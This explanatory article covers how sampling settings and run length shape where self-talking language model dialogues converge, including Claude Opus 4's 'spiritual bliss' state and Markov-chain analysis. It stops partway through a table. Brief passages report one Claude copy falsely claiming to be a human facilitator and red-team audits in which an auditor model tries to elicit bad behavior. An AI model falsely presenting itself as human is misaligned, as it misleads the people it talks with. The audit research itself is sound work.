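# How temperature, sampling settings and conversation length affect where model-to-model dialogues converge

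## Model dialogues without a human, and what convergence means

A free-running dialogue is a conversation in which language models answer only each other, or themselves, with no human input after the opening. A language model is a program that takes in a text and writes a continuation, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Ordinarily a person supplies the text and reads the reply. In a free-running dialogue, a short script passes each reply back in as the next message until the script stops.

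A conversation between models with no human involved often drifts toward a single recurring subject or mood, or ends with the models repeating the same sentence to each other. The outcome depends on the model and on choices that write-ups sometimes leave out, such as how much randomness goes into choosing each word and how many messages the script allows.

### How the loop works

Most experiments use two copies of the same model, which share no memory and exchange only text. A chat model's input has a fixed format, with a system prompt (a standing instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant") followed by messages that alternate between a user and the model. The script that runs the dialogue gives each copy's messages to the other as user messages.

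*What happens when we remove safety-conscious refusal tendencies from a model*, a LessWrong post about Google's Gemma 4, describes how its dialogues between two copies of a model work. It credits Andy Ayrey's *Infinite Backrooms*, an earlier project of AI-to-AI conversations, with making the format popular. Both copies have the same system prompt. To start the dialogue, copy A receives a seed prompt as though a user had typed it. One of the seeds is "You have complete freedom. Feel free to pursue whatever you want." A's reply is turn 1. The script sends that reply to copy B as B's first user message, and B never sees the seed. B's reply is turn 2, which goes to A. A then writes turn 3 from an input containing the seed, its own first message and B's reply.

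The seed's share of the input shrinks quickly. If each reply runs to 200 words, the eleven-word seed makes up about half a percent of the conversation A reads before writing turn 11, and the models wrote the rest. Each copy also sees itself as the assistant and the other copy as the user, which can confuse the models about their situation. A reader commenting under *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a survey of such dialogues, reported that when two copies of Claude talk without a system prompt explaining the arrangement, the smaller Claude models often struggle to accept that the other party is Claude.

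A turn is one message by one participant. A run is one complete dialogue from seed prompt to stop, and run length is the number of turns in it. The simplest stopping rule is a fixed limit. In the Gemma experiment, the limit was 50 turns, but a run stopped early after six identical messages in a row because the experimenter had a single graphics card and wanted to save time. Other experiments let the models end the conversation.

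A conversation that has begun to repeat does not always keep repeating, so stopping it early can miss later changes. *models have some pretty funny attractor states* includes an exchange in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 said goodbye, sent four empty messages in a row, and then started writing sentences again. A rule that stopped after four identical messages would have recorded that run as finished.

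### Claude Opus 4 in conversation with itself

The best-known case is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety document for its models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic connected two instances of Opus 4 and gave them minimal, open-ended prompts. The Gemma experiment later borrowed its "complete freedom" seed from these prompts. The word counts in the card come from 200 runs of 30 turns each. Anthropic does not define a turn for this experiment, but elsewhere in the card it counts each message as a turn ("32 turns (16 each)"), so 30 turns most likely means 15 messages from each instance.

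In 90 to 100 percent of the interactions, the two copies soon began discussing consciousness, self-awareness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and moved on to spiritual or poetic writing. By 30 turns, most of the runs had reached themes of cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji, or messages that were mostly blank space. The word "consciousness" appears in all 200 transcripts, on average about 96 times in each, or about three times per message. Anthropic named the end of this progression the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. The 90 to 100 percent figure applies only to the philosophical opening. Anthropic says that "most" runs reached the spiritual ending but gives no number.

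Anthropic let the models end some of these conversations at any point, which they did after about 7 turns on average. These shorter dialogues also turned to consciousness and gratitude, but they typically ended there, without going on to emoji and silence.

If Anthropic had stopped every run at turn 7, it would have described Claude Opus 4 as a model that likes to discuss its own mind and then thanks its partner at length, and nobody would have written about spiritual bliss. Both descriptions would be accurate for the turns they cover. The comparison is imperfect because a model needs some instruction or tool to end a conversation, so its input in the 7-turn dialogues differs from the start. A conversation heading for a goodbye may also reach the thank-yous sooner. A cleaner test would classify the first 7 turns of the 30-turn transcripts, but Anthropic does not report one.

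Even "bliss" may be a stage rather than an end. Bowman and Fish, the two Anthropic researchers who worked on these experiments, describe a series of distinct phases in *Claude Finds God*, a July 2025 interview. Coherent talk about consciousness becomes more and more speculative, then manic and joyful, and then calm. Bowman said that long runs may have many empty turns and then a single candle emoji. Fish added that extrapolating from any one phase would lead a reader to predict the next one wrongly. Someone who saw only the early messages, for instance, would expect ever deeper philosophy. Neither of them gave turn numbers for the phases.

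Claude also entered the same bliss state in Anthropic's automated audits, in which one model plays a human user and tries to draw bad behavior out of Claude. These are not strictly free-running dialogues, since the auditor has a goal and Claude often has a task or a role. Claude entered the state within 50 turns in about 13 percent of these interactions. In one, it began by describing a criminal network with cryptocurrency laundering and dead drops, and ended with single Chinese characters and Buddhist phrases about a gateless gate. The true rate at 50 turns may be higher, because audits generally stopped at 32 turns and Anthropic does not say how many of those it counted went further.

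### What counts as convergence

People say that a dialogue "converged" when they mean rather different things.

Thematic convergence is movement toward the same subject or mood, whatever the wording. For example, one copy might write "The river has carried us both home tonight," and the other might answer "Yes, and the sea was keeping a place for our small boats." The messages share few words, but both use water to express a peaceful sense of belonging, and a third message would probably do the same.

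In a verbatim loop, the two sides repeat the same or nearly the same words from turn to turn. For example, one copy of a model writes "Thank you, I am here whenever you need me," and the other replies with the same sentence.

Both kinds of convergence occur in practice. *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, from the AI safety research program MATS, paired many models with copies of themselves for 30 turns on five open-ended seed prompts, with some variations. In a variation that asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to talk about climbing, the copies discussed training and gym grades sensibly for a while, then ended up repeating the line "Grades are local" to each other word for word. Two copies of OLMo, an open model, got stuck exchanging farewells, wishing each other calm harbors, kind tides and guiding stars in new words each time.

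An average can make repetition in a single run look like a habit of the model. In Anthropic's emoji counts for Claude Opus 4, the spiral emoji occurs 15 times per transcript on average, but only 33 of the 200 transcripts contain it. One of them contains it 2,725 times, about nine tenths of all the spirals in the experiment. In that run, one or both copies of the model had started repeating the symbol mechanically, and the average spreads those repetitions over runs where this didn't happen.

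An attractor is a state or region that a system tends to enter from different starting points and then stay in. The word comes from the mathematics of systems that change over time. Nautilus' *This Is What Happens When AI Talks to Itself*, a magazine piece on the Claude experiment, uses a looser definition, "a set of patterns that consistently play out in complex systems," which omits that the system stays there. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) look for stable sets of behaviors that conversations settle into regardless of topic. They compared debates among seven models on 20 controversial topics and found that a model debating itself follows a path characteristic of that model.

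Showing convergence therefore means showing that conversations enter a state and that they stay in it. For Claude Opus 4, the evidence that they enter one is good. Bowman wrote prompts meant to steer the conversations toward the dark prophecies found in *Infinite Backrooms*, but he got almost none and kept getting bliss. He also said that a prompt can steer the models elsewhere, so the tendency has limits. The evidence that they stay is weaker, because a 30-turn run that reaches a state shortly before the end shows very little about whether it would have remained there.

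A fixed turn limit can make a temporary state look like an end state. In one 30-turn run from the MATS survey, a copy of Claude Opus 4.5 claimed to have been a human facilitator all along. A reader commenting under *models have some pretty funny attractor states* pointed out that the other copy had replied with a question, and that the conversation would have continued without the limit. The reader thought the claim looked like a temporary slip. The survey's author replied that the claim to be secretly human had come up only once, and that there had not been many runs.

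That reply raises another distinction, between convergence within one run and agreement between runs. A dialogue converges when its later messages stop moving away from one another. Separate dialogues agree when they arrive at the same place. Either can happen without the other. Some of the OLMo dialogues locked into loops, one of minimalist poetry and others of essays, while the dialogues that hadn't looped were still discussing physics or telling stories when they reached the limit. Several runs had settled, but they had no common destination. In the early turns of the Claude Opus 4 experiment, nearly all the runs agreed, because they were talking about consciousness, but none had settled, because they had yet to move on to gratitude and silence. Fish was surprised by this kind of agreement on reading the transcripts, since every conversation seemed to follow much the same course, with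 differences in flavor and in the exact end point.

To call something an attractor of a model, a researcher needs to show that runs get stuck there and that many separate runs do so. A single run may get stuck because of its opening messages, and many runs may share a topic at turn 10 only because they started in similar ways.

### Four settings, and two questions about each

Temperature is the number that divides a model's token scores before the model draws its next token. The lower it is, the more the model favors the most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, limits the draw to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The third setting is run length, and the fourth is the history rule, which determines whether each copy sees all of the earlier text, only the latest part, a summary, or retrieved pieces. Some such rule is unavoidable once a conversation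 outgrows the context window, which is the most text a model can read when it writes its next message.

Anthropic reports the run length of the Claude Opus 4 dialogues but not the temperature, top-p value or history rule, so the most cited example of convergence cannot show whether the bliss state would persist if any of those three settings changed. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarizes later repetitions on newer Claude models, which found other dominant subjects. Because those repetitions changed the model, they do not isolate the effect of the settings.

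Each setting may change how fast a dialogue converges, where it ends up, or both. Suppose an experimenter raises the temperature and finds that at turn 30 the copies are still thanking each other and have not fallen silent. The higher temperature may have led to a different final state, or it may only have slowed the conversation down, so that the silence would have come at turn 60. Only a longer run can show which explanation is right.

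The same ambiguity arises in Anthropic's audits, where the variable was the presence of a task. By turn 50, 13 percent of them had reached the bliss state, which could mean that a task usually keeps Claude Opus 4 out of that state or merely delays it. Anthropic also ran a subset of the audits to 100 turns and reports that these "generally" led to surprising behavior related to spirituality and gratitude. The natural reading is that the task mostly delayed the bliss state and did much less to change where the dialogues ended up, but this evidence is only suggestive, because Anthropic does not say how it chose the subset or how many runs "generally" covers.

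Unlike the other three settings, run length does not by itself change how fast a dialogue converges or where, as long as the limit is not in the models' prompts. Such a limit cannot affect the text generated before it, so it only determines how much of the dialogue the researcher observes. Longer runs do have an indirect effect because they fill the context window, and from then on the history rule determines what text the models receive.

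## How temperature and nucleus sampling pick each token

Temperature and nucleus sampling both affect how a model chooses a single token from a list of scores. A 200-word message takes roughly 270 such choices. The model adds each chosen token to the text, then uses the extended text to compute the next scores.

### From scores to probabilities

Before writing a token, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which often has 100,000 entries or more. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

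$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $T$ is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponentials make every value positive, and dividing by their sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. The name "temperature" comes from statistical physics, as the University of New Mexico's teaching guide *The temperature parameter* (2026) explains. The Boltzmann distribution has almost the same form, and it describes a system that stays near its lowest-energy states when cold and spreads over many states when hot.

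Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with scores 3, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 23.80. The first token therefore has probability 20.09/23.80, or 0.844, and the other two have 0.114 and 0.042. A temperature of 0.5 doubles every score before the exponential, and the probabilities become 0.980, 0.018 and 0.002. A temperature of 2 halves the scores, and the probabilities become 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140.

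Temperature changes the odds between tokens but not their ranking. The odds of token $i$ against token $j$ are $e^{(z_i - z_j)/T}$, so in the example the odds of the first token against the second are about 7.4 to 1 at temperature 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds, to about 55 to 1, and doubling it takes their square root, about 2.7 to 1.

Entropy puts the spread of the whole distribution into one number:

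$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy, measured in bits, is zero when one token is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The maximum for three tokens is 1.58 bits. The table gives the example's entropy values and the number of tokens that remain after nucleus sampling with p = 0.9.

| Temperature | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Entropy before the cut (bits) | Tokens left at top-p 0.9 |
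|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.980 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 | 0.76 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.231 | 0.140 | 1.31 | 3 |

### What nucleus sampling does to the result

With p = 0.9, the software keeps the most likely tokens, in order, until their probabilities total at least 0.9, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. At temperature 1, the first token has a probability of only 0.844, so the software also keeps the second, which brings the total to 0.958. It discards the third, and rescaling raises the first two probabilities to 0.881 and 0.119.

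At temperature 2, the first two tokens have a combined probability of only 0.860, below the 0.9 cutoff, so all three stay. At temperature 0.5, the first token passes 0.9 by itself, so it is the only candidate and the model always picks it, as in greedy decoding.

For these scores, sampling at any temperature below about 0.81 is equivalent to greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token. A researcher who compared temperatures of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 at this position would therefore get the same token each time.

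Without the top-p cut, a temperature of 0.5 leaves a 2 percent chance of picking a token other than the most likely one. If the model faced the same three-way choice at every position in a 100-token message, it would pick a less likely token at least once in 87 percent of messages. With top-p at 0.9, it would never do so. A write-up that gives only "temperature 0.5" is incomplete because it could describe either experiment.

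The order of the two operations also matters. The example applies temperature first, but Google's *Content generation parameters* suggests the opposite order, since it describes top-p as choosing the candidates and the model as then selecting among them "by using temperature". If the software applies top-p first, to the probabilities at temperature 1, two tokens remain candidates whatever the temperature. The second token then has a chance of nearly 2 percent at temperature 0.5, where applying temperature first would exclude it, and the third can't appear even at temperature 2.

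### Why software cuts off the unlikely tokens

Softmax never gives a token a probability of zero. In a large vocabulary, the small probabilities of unlikely tokens add up, and their total grows as the temperature rises. If one sensible token scores 20 points above each of 100,000 nonsensical ones, its probability is 99.98 percent at temperature 1, 86 percent at 1.5 and 18 percent at 2. Real scores are less tidy, but the example shows how text can stay readable over a range of temperatures and then become nonsense at higher ones.

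Holtzman and colleagues introduced nucleus sampling to deal with this tail in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019, usually cited as 2020). They found that, with the models of the time, methods that always look for the most probable text produced bland or incoherent writing or got stuck in repetitive loops, while sampling from the full distribution sometimes picked unreliable tokens from the tail. Keeping only the nucleus avoided both problems, and they judged it the best method then available for long texts.

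*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) offers a theoretical explanation for why such a crude cut works. A model's probabilities are estimates of how often each token would really come next, and the model mistakenly gives a small positive probability to some tokens that could never come next. If these errors have a maximum size, any token with a probability above that maximum must be a real possibility. Discarding every token below a suitable threshold can therefore guarantee that the model never samples an impossible one, but it also removes rare tokens that would have been fine.

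Top-k sampling is an older and simpler method that keeps the k most likely tokens, for example 50. Since temperature doesn't change the ranking, top-k keeps the same tokens at every temperature. In the three-token example, k = 2 always leaves two candidates. The weakness of top-k is that k is fixed, while the number of good candidates varies. The first word of a story may have hundreds and the last piece of a long name only one, so k = 50 suits neither. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) criticizes top-k for not taking entropy into account.

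Min-p sets its cutoff relative to the probability of the most likely token. At 0.1, it keeps every token at least a tenth as probable as the top one. When the software applies temperature first, this setting keeps every token whose score is within 2.3 × T points of the best. In the three-token example, min-p at 0.1 keeps the same numbers of tokens as top-p at 0.9, but the two rules differ in the 100,000-token example. At temperature 2, top-p includes almost 88,000 nonsensical tokens to reach a total of 0.9, while min-p discards all of them.

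### The dispute over min-p

*Turning Up the Heat* (2024), which introduced min-p, reports that the method consistently beat existing ones in quality and diversity, and that human raters preferred its output. The reported advantage was largest at high temperatures, where top-p's scores often dropped more steeply.

*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) disputes the general claim, partly by examining a second round of human ratings from the min-p team. The second round changed the competing method's top-p values from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.9 and 0.95. A top-p of 0.1 is a weak baseline for comparing diversity because it comes close to greedy decoding, leaving a single candidate whenever the most likely token has a probability of at least 10 percent.

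In the new ratings, min-p came out ahead in some conditions, such as a "high" diversity setting at temperature 2 and a "low" diversity setting at temperature 3. But min-p scored better on both quality and diversity when the temperature was lowered to 1 for the "high" setting and 2 for the "low" setting. Lowering the temperature would therefore give better and more varied text, and at those lower temperatures min-p had no apparent advantage over top-p or plain sampling.

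For a person choosing one setting to write with, the critics have the better argument. Both papers nevertheless found an advantage for min-p at high temperatures, and they disagree mainly about whether anyone should use temperatures that high. An experimenter studying how temperature affects a dialogue has to use them. At temperature 2, the choice between top-p and min-p may determine whether the copies exchange sentences or fragments, so the experimenter can't assume that a result obtained with one holds for the other.

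### Why a chat model may barely respond to temperature

A language model learns from a large amount of text by many writers, who would continue the same sentence in different ways. Post-training then turns it into a chat assistant by rewarding answers that people or other models prefer. This tends to concentrate probability on fewer continuations, and a sharply peaked distribution is hard to flatten.

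If the scores in the three-token example are 10, 1 and 0 instead of 3, 1 and 0, the first token has a probability of 0.9998 at temperature 1 and 0.996 at temperature 1.5. With top-p at 0.9, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 has no effect, because the first token remains the only candidate until the temperature passes about 3.3.

However, the probability distribution is more sharply peaked at some positions than at others. Once a model has begun a familiar phrase, the next few tokens are nearly determined. Only a few positions, such as the first word of an answer, have several likely tokens. In a dialogue, an early choice at one of these positions can decide the subject, so temperature might matter a great deal at a few positions and hardly at all elsewhere.

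In an example from the University of New Mexico guide, a model had to suggest one unconventional name for a cat, three times at each of three temperatures. All three answers at temperature 0.2 contained "Sir Whiskerflame", usually followed by "von Purrington", and so did all three at 0.7. Other names, including "SpaghettiOs" and "Zorblax", appeared only at 1.4, where the third answer was still similar to the earlier ones: "Sir Whiskerclaw".

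The same guide shows attempts by Qwen3 14B, a fairly small open model, at the worst possible opening sentence for a novel. At temperatures of both 0.2 and 0.7, one attempt began on a stormy night in 1823 and another with "the worst of all possible times". These few outputs were selected as representative, so they illustrate the pattern but don't measure it. They also come from separate requests with no shared history. In a dialogue, an unusual word stays in the history, and its effect may grow or fade over the following turns.

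A broader 2024 study by Peeperkorn and colleagues, summarized in the guide, supports this. Temperature correlated weakly with novelty and moderately with incoherence, and had no relationship with how typical or cohesive the texts were. Peaked probabilities would help explain the weak link with novelty, though the study measured finished texts, not the probabilities behind them. The results also suggest that raising the temperature may make a model's sentences incoherent before it changes the model's ideas.

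### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical runs

At temperature zero the softmax formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead. On a commercial server this setting usually isn't deterministic, although in theory the same input should give the same output every time, and the University of New Mexico calls the setting "purely deterministic".

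In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested whether a model always produces the same text at temperature zero. They requested 1,000 completions from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model, and got 80 different texts, according to *The Unseen Variable*, an article on their work.

Rounding is part of the explanation. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, gives an extreme case. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

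A model computes its scores from many such sums, and adding in a different order can change the scores' last digits. With scores of 3, 1 and 0 this would make no difference, since the first token leads by 2 points. But occasionally two tokens are almost tied, and a tiny change swaps their ranking. The model then continues from a different word, and the rest of the text can differ too.

The order changes mainly because batch sizes vary, according to an explanation from He's team that Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes on his blog. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, whose size rises and falls with demand, and the software divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes. The output at temperature zero can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Servers built on ordinary processors or Google's TPU chips have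 the same problem as those built on graphics cards. Many people had blamed parallel processing, in which many calculations run side by side and may finish in a different sequence each time, but the team found that this is not the main cause.

The team then replaced the relevant routines with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With this change, all 1,000 completions were identical, which is strong evidence that they had found the cause.

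A fifty-turn dialogue takes fifty separate requests, and this effect can change a token in any of them. A token swapped in turn 3 becomes part of every later input. A dialogue at temperature zero on a shared server is therefore one sample of what the model may do, and the experimenter needs to repeat it like any other. Someone who runs one conversation at a time on their own machine keeps the batch size constant and should avoid most of the problem.

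### Which models still accept a temperature

Users can no longer choose the temperature for many of the newest commercial models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and warns that some values produce an error. The instruction was the same for Claude Fable 5.1, and LiteLLM, a tool that connects software to many AI providers, reports that any non-default temperature or top-p causes an error with that model. Anthropic introduced these restrictions in stages. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, developers could still set temperature or top-p, but not both in the same request.

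OpenAI's rule depends on reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove temperature and top-p unless the effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so developers can't set their temperature. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, which implies that developers can set their temperature when reasoning is off. A researcher comparing temperatures on these three models would need to keep reasoning off in every run, including those at the default temperature. Otherwise, the runs could differ in both reasoning and temperature.

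Google has deprecated all three sampling settings for its Gemini 3 models, saying the model "manages its own sampling", and tells developers to remove them when moving to Gemini 4. For more predictable output, it recommends a system instruction with explicit rules. This helps little in a free-running dialogue, because the rules would influence what the copies talk about.

Some services accept sampling settings but ignore them. Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* documentation says this happens with custom temperature, top-k and top-p values, and OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many providers, does the same for Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher who varied the temperature in either case would get no error and would find that it made no difference, because the setting was never applied. Schmalbach, a developer who wrote about the change, reports that Google plans to have future generations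 of Gemini reject the settings with an error, which would be safer for research because researchers would know the settings had no effect.

Researchers who use default settings still need to report them, because defaults vary even within one company. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, lists default temperatures of 0.6 for its Kimi K2 series, 1.0 for the Kimi K2 Thinking series and 0.0 for the older Moonshot v1. Its Kimi K2.6 has a fixed temperature and a fixed top-p of 0.95. "Default settings" may therefore mean greedy decoding for one model and sampling at temperature 1.0 for another. Researchers who want to choose the temperature, top-p and the order in which they are applied mostly have to run open models on their own hardware.

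Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* also advises against setting the temperature below 1.0, because this may cause "unexpected behavior, looping, or degraded performance", particularly on complex mathematical or reasoning tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 guide has no comparable warning. Google's warning is about a model answering a person, and a dialogue between two copies may behave differently. But the warning fits what Holtzman and colleagues saw in much older models, which fell into loops when the software kept choosing the most probable text.

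## Why a self-feeding dialogue settles: a mathematical account

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proved that when a model keeps continuing its own text, the opening eventually stops affecting what it writes. For a real model, this may take longer than anyone could run it, so simpler calculations are more useful for understanding a dialogue of 30 or 1,000 turns.

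### A language model as a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a process that moves at random from state to state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. For a language model, the state is the text in its context window. Suppose the vocabulary has V tokens and the window holds up to K tokens. Each new token makes the text longer until the window is full. After that, the oldest token drops out each time the model adds one.

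With two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three, there are 14 possible texts: two of length one, four of length two and eight of length three. From 01, the model can move to 010 or 011. If it moves to 011 and then writes a 0, the window holds 110.

Once the window is full, it stays full, so the model never returns to the shorter texts, but it can get from any full window to any other. At any temperature above zero, softmax gives every token a positive probability, so the model has some chance, however small, of writing any K tokens in a row, and those tokens then fill the window.

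The chain therefore has exactly one stationary distribution, a set of probabilities, one for each text, that another step doesn't change. As a run continues, the probability that it is at a given text approaches that text's probability in the stationary distribution, whatever the opening.

A thousand dialogues could reach their stationary distribution while each of them still moved from subject to subject. Kirby explains in *Simulating Language 8*, a set of lecture slides on how languages evolve, that languages can likewise go on changing while the chance of seeing each one stays the same. Dialogues will share a theme only if the stationary distribution gives that theme most of the probability, which the theorem doesn't predict.

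Zekri and colleagues also limit how far a run can be from the stationary distribution after n tokens, provided n is at least K:

$$\left|P_n(i \to j) - \pi_j\right| \le (1-2\varepsilon)^{\lfloor n/K \rfloor - 1}$$

Here $P_n(i \to j)$ is the probability that a run starting from text i is at text j after n tokens, and $\pi_j$ is the stationary probability of text j. The exponent contains $\lfloor n/K \rfloor$ (n/K rounded down), the number of times the model has completely refilled its window. The speed of convergence depends on ε, the smallest probability, over all pairs of full windows, of getting from one to the other in exactly K tokens.

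If K is 3 and ε is 0.05, for example, the limit is 0.39 after 30 tokens and 0.00003 after 300.

### A model with 14 possible texts

To show the effect of temperature, Zekri and colleagues trained a small GPT-style model on a sequence of 40 zeros and ones, in which each digit depended on whether the sum of the previous three was even. They then computed all the probabilities of moving between the 14 texts. At temperature 1, the chain took about 300 steps of one token each to reach its stationary distribution, compared with about 30 at temperature 2. At temperature 0.2, it had not reached it after a million steps.

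The rule behind the training sequence helps explain the difference. Suppose each digit is 0 if the previous three digits have an even sum and 1 if the sum is odd. A model that always followed this rule would repeat one of four patterns forever, depending on the first three digits: all zeros, all ones, 01 or 0011. To change patterns, a model must generate a digit that breaks the rule.

If the correct digit scores 5 points more than the wrong one, the probability of a wrong digit is 0.7 percent at temperature 1, 7.6 percent at temperature 2, and about one in 70 billion at temperature 0.2. The 5-point gap is illustrative, but any sizeable gap has a similar effect. At a low temperature, the model almost never leaves its pattern, although it can in principle.

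### Why the theorem gives little guidance about real models

In a real model, ε is extremely small. There are V^K possible full windows, and their probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/V^K. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a window of just 1,000 tokens, which is about four 200-word messages, ε is at most 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰. The formula's upper bound therefore stays close to 1 for any practical run. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the bound rules out almost nothing.

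When Zekri and colleagues compared their toy model with larger ones, they set ε to one in a million. This is far too high for a real language model, because with a vocabulary of 100,000, ε is at most 10⁻¹⁰ even when the window holds only two tokens.

The formula gives an upper limit on settling time, so a real dialogue may settle much sooner. ε depends on the least likely text, perhaps a window full of random punctuation, and how often that text occurs doesn't matter for a study of themes. The share of runs discussing consciousness could become steady long before the probability of every individual text does.

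Many experiments also end before the theorem applies. A 30-turn dialogue with 200-word messages contains about 8,000 tokens. If the window holds 200,000, it fills up only around turn 740, and until then the text keeps growing and no state can occur twice. A dialogue between two copies can still be a Markov chain, but its state is more complicated than that of one model continuing its own text, because it has to include both copies' inputs and whose turn it is. A script that summarizes old text also produces a different chain from one that drops the oldest tokens.

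A dialogue can therefore stay near one theme for a very long time even though nothing traps it there permanently. In *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, Sana and Wolf (2026) proved a result of this kind for a different type of model, the masked language model, which fills in blanks using the words on both sides. They studied what happens when such a model repeatedly blanks out a token in a text and fills it in again.

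At high temperatures, if no token influences the others too strongly, the text quickly loses its connection to the starting point. The number of token replacements this takes grows only slightly faster than the length of the text. At low temperatures, if the model prefers its top choices by a clear enough margin, the time needed to leave a group of texts with related meanings grows exponentially. Experiments that varied temperature and text length showed a corresponding change, including cases where the text stayed trapped for a long time.

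This is the closest mathematical result to what people report about dialogues, but it concerns a masked model, which rewrites its text in place. A dialogue keeps its old messages unchanged and adds new ones, so the proof doesn't apply directly.

### When a dialogue really is trapped

Greedy decoding breaks the assumption that every token has a positive probability. The same window always leads to the same next window. Since there are only finitely many windows, a model with a fixed sliding window must eventually repeat one, and from then on it cycles through the same sequence forever.

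A window of three binary digits has to repeat within eight steps, but with a real vocabulary the same argument allows a cycle longer than any text ever written. The loops that Holtzman and colleagues saw in older models appeared far sooner, so they must have come from the probabilities those models had learned, not from the finite number of windows.

The argument also depends on a sliding context window and exactly deterministic software. If the model still sees the whole history, every input is new, so a greedy model could count upward from 1 without repeating itself until the window was full. On a shared server, rounding differences can occasionally push a dialogue out of its cycle.

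Nucleus sampling keeps some randomness, but its cutoff makes some moves between texts impossible. ε can then be zero, which makes the formula's limit always 1. The dialogue may still have a single stationary distribution, but Zekri and colleagues' proof no longer guarantees it.

Suppose two copies of a model keep exchanging the same ten-token farewell, and each of its tokens has a probability of 0.99. Without a cutoff, the chance of at least one different token is nearly 10 percent per message, so the copies would repeat the farewell word for word about ten times on average before something changed. With top-p at 0.9, only the expected token can be sampled at each step, so the farewell can't change unless the probabilities do, for instance because earlier messages drop out of the context window.

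A trap can also contain many different texts. Two copies might be able to say goodbye in thousands of ways but be unable to return to any other subject. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, use "sink" for a state or set of states that a chain can enter but not leave. A chain with several sinks ends up in one of them, and the starting point affects which one, so the seed prompt would permanently influence such a dialogue.

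### A model with two states

A much simpler chain, which tracks only whether a dialogue is in a particular theme, is easier to compare with experiments. As an example with invented numbers, suppose every run starts outside the theme. On each turn, a run outside the theme has a 5 percent chance of entering it, and a run inside has a 0.5 percent chance of leaving.

Let a be the chance of entering, b the chance of leaving and $s_n$ the share of runs in the theme at turn n. The runs in the theme at the next turn are those that were there and stayed, plus those that have just entered:

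$$s_{n+1} = (1-b)\,s_n + a\,(1-s_n)$$

Starting from zero, this gives

$$s_n = \frac{a}{a+b}\left[1-(1-a-b)^n\right]$$

The fraction in front is the long-run share, and a + b determines how quickly the runs approach it. Griffiths and Kalish derive the same two quantities for a chain of speakers who choose between two languages.

With the chosen numbers, 30 percent of runs are in the theme at turn 7, 74 percent at turn 30 and 91 percent in the long run. An experimenter who stopped at turn 7 would conclude that only a minority of runs enter the theme, although nothing about the model changes between turn 7 and turn 30.

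The average stay in the theme lasts 200 turns, which is hard to distinguish from a permanent stay in a 30-turn experiment. If runs could never leave the theme, 79 percent of them would be in it at turn 30 instead of 74 percent. With 200 runs, that is about 157 runs instead of 149, and chance alone typically changes such a count by about six.

The full transcripts contain better evidence. If the chance of leaving is 0.5 percent, about 14 departures should occur in those 200 runs, while a true trap would produce none. With only ten runs, the experimenter would have an even chance of seeing no departures and might wrongly conclude that the theme was permanent.

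In a real dialogue, the theme probably becomes harder to leave over time, because the copies are reading a history increasingly full of it. In this model, a run that has spent 50 turns in the theme is as likely to leave as one that has just arrived. The probabilities at each step actually depend on the entire text, and the label "in the theme" leaves out most of what matters. Modeling a dialogue that passes through several phases, as Claude Opus 4's did, would also require more than two states.

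### How temperature could change speed, destination or both

Halving both chances, to 2.5 and 0.25 percent, slows a dialogue down without changing where it ends up. The share of runs in the theme is then only 16 percent at turn 7 and 52 percent at turn 30, but it still reaches 91 percent in the long run. If both chances are 2.75 percent instead, the runs approach their final distribution as fast as in the original example, but the long-run share is only 50 percent, with 16 percent at turn 7 and 41 percent at turn 30. Since both cases give 16 percent at turn 7, an experimenter couldn't tell at that point whether a dialogue was slower or had a different destination.

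Temperature would normally affect both the chance of entering the theme and the chance of leaving it. Suppose that on each turn a single choice between two tokens decides whether the dialogue enters or leaves, and that at temperature 1 the chances are the original 5 percent for entering and 0.5 percent for leaving. The softmax formula then determines the chances at other temperatures.

| Temperature | Chance of entering, per turn | Chance of leaving, per turn | In theme at turn 7 | In theme at turn 30 | In theme in the long run |
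|---|---|---|---|---|---|
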